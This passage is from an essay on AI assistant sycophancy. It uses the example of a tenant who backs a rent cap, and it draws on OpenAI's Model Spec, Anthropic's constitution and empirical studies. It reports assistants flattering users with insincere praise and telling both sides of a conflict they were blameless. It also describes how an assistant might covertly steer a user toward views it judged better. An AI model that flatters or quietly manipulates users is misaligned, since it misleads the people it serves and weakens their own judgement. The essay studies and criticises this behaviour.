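OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a version organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

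*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a blog post by Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the passage closest to the tenant's situation. Under that passage, the model should neither optimise for the user's "immediate approval" nor privately decide what the user really wants and act on that. It should instead consider how the user might respond to relevant information, or to a chance to think more carefully, and bring these up "when appropriate". It must not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has made.

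An assistant that wrote "you make a strong case" only to please the tenant would be making the first mistake. One that decided a better-informed tenant would oppose the cap, and steered them that way, would be making the second. A middle course would be to mention that some landlords might sell, but "when appropriate" leaves the model to judge whether someone who has only explained an opinion should hear this. That is a hard case, and OpenAI's examples don't settle it because they concern choices, such as whether to send an angry email, rather than opinions with no decision attached. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

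Other parts of the new Spec could lead an assistant in different directions.

| What OpenAI asks of its models | What it might mean for the tenant |
|---|---|
| Help people understand and decide for themselves | The assistant gives facts on both sides |
| Follow relevant social norms | The assistant doesn't contradict someone who is only sharing a view |
| Adapt style to the user's preferences | The assistant is warm, and perhaps full of praise |
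| Use earlier conversations without reading too much into them | The assistant remembers the doubt about small landlords, but doesn't assume that the tenant always wants agreement |

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, asked models to be objective by default and not to steer users with an agenda. That is easy to apply when the tenant asks whether rent caps reduce building. If the tenant doesn't ask, objectivity still rules out false or slanted statements, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant should volunteer a true one.

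Many of the rules are also only defaults. In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) said it made as many of them as possible "guidelines", the weakest kind, to avoid being paternalistic. Context or a user's history can override a guideline without the user asking, and Mowshowitz reports that this still holds. So if offering the other side is a guideline, the assistant could stop doing so after a month in which the tenant has dismissed every objection. The tenant might not notice, because Mowshowitz says that models should, where possible, use what they remember silently or naturally. Using memory this way is also hard to reconcile with telling the tenant that they made the same argument on Tuesday.

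The Spec describes intended behaviour, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as admitting that its current models do not yet fully follow it. Conlon and Schwardmann found the slant in every model they tested, including OpenAI models from shortly before the October revision.

### Anthropic's emphasis on character

Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action, and thinks the two have moved further apart. A model that works from character has to respond as an honest and considerate listener would. That rules out insincere praise, but honest and considerate people differ over whether to object to an opinion unasked, so this approach probably leaves at least as much to the model's judgement as OpenAI's does. It hasn't removed the slant either, since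 the models Conlon and Schwardmann tested included recent versions of Claude.

### Objecting when nobody has asked

If the tenant writes three paragraphs about why the cap is fair and asks nothing, some people would still want the assistant to raise the strongest opposing point. They argue from the number of people an assistant reaches, which Conlon and Schwardmann put at a billion a week for ChatGPT by 2026. A friend who always agrees affects one person, who may hear objections from other friends. If the same assistant agrees with everyone in the city, both supporters and opponents of the cap lose a chance to hear an objection. Cheng and colleagues add that people seek advice partly to discover their blind spots, and that someone who mistakes uncritical approval for objective advice could end up worse off than with no advice. On this view, the assistant should help the tenant stay open to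 reconsidering, even if the tenant's opinion doesn't change.

One argument against having assistants challenge users is that adults explain their opinions to think aloud, to complain or to be understood, not to ask for advice, and they are entitled to do so without correction. Another is that employees of the company that made the assistant would have to decide which opinions deserve an objection. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues against concentrating control of AI in the hands of a few, and a few employees choosing the objections that a billion people hear would be that kind of control. An agreeable assistant pushes different users in different directions, but one that challenges them could push many the same way, even if its developers didn't intend it to. In Frantzi and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot with no assigned view still moved people's opinions towards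 feminism on average.

Those who favour challenge can reply that an agreeable assistant isn't neutral either. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, researchers described the same conflicts to the default assistant from each side, and in about a quarter of cases it told both sides they weren't at fault. People who consider such an assistant unbiased haven't really chosen to be flattered.

This is a good reason to stop the flattery, but it doesn't justify unrequested objections, which are attempts to influence the tenant's opinion. Withholding undeserved praise leaves that opinion alone. People who defend a right to speak without correction can therefore accept most of the remedies for entrenchment, including accurate restatement and balanced facts in answer to questions. They can also let users ask for more challenge, but users who already think their assistant is impartial have little reason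 to ask.

Three versions of the tenant show where each position works.

In this case the tenant's view is well founded. The tenant writes that local rents have risen faster than local wages, and quotes the correct figures. Routine objections would do harm here, but people who want assistants to challenge users can reply that they want objections only in proportion to the evidence. That reply works for the figures, but no amount of evidence settles how to weigh the interests of the tenant's neighbours against those of people still looking for a flat. The case for not challenging the tenant is strongest on that point, because any objection would partly reflect the values of whoever trained the model.

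The tenant may want comfort, as when they write at midnight, after the landlord's letter, that they are exhausted and afraid of having to move. A paragraph about landlords' costs would be unkind and wouldn't help. The assistant can acknowledge the fear without judging the dispute, much as the trained listeners in Israel made people feel understood without agreeing with them. It shouldn't tell the tenant they are in the right, because people who were told this in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were less willing to make peace than people who were criticized. If the tenant is about to send the landlord a furious reply, the assistant should ask whether it could wait until morning, but leave the decision to the tenant.

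**A drift into false belief.** Over three weeks, the tenant goes from suspecting that the landlord wants them out, to thinking that the landlord reads their post, to being certain that the council is helping. They never ask whether any of this is true. An assistant that waits for a question would fail this tenant, because people stop asking once they are certain. Even a strong defender of autonomy can accept questioning a factual claim, because it doesn't impose a political opinion, and people can hardly decide for themselves based on things that never happened.

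The last case is difficult in practice because each message goes only slightly further than the one before, so the assistant has to compare it with earlier messages to notice the drift. The assistant could also be wrong to doubt the tenant, since a landlord might really be opening the post. Asking what the tenant has seen and what else could explain it makes sense either way, and avoids the harm of agreeing with a false belief or flatly denying a true one.

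An assistant therefore has good reason to speak up unasked when someone is about to do something they may regret, or makes a factual claim that goes well beyond the evidence. Neither is true of a tenant who is only explaining why a cap seems fair. There, the assistant could restate the view accurately and ask, "Would you like to hear the best case against it?" This is less intrusive than volunteering the facts, as the invented reply with the remedies did, and developers could easily measure how many people say yes.
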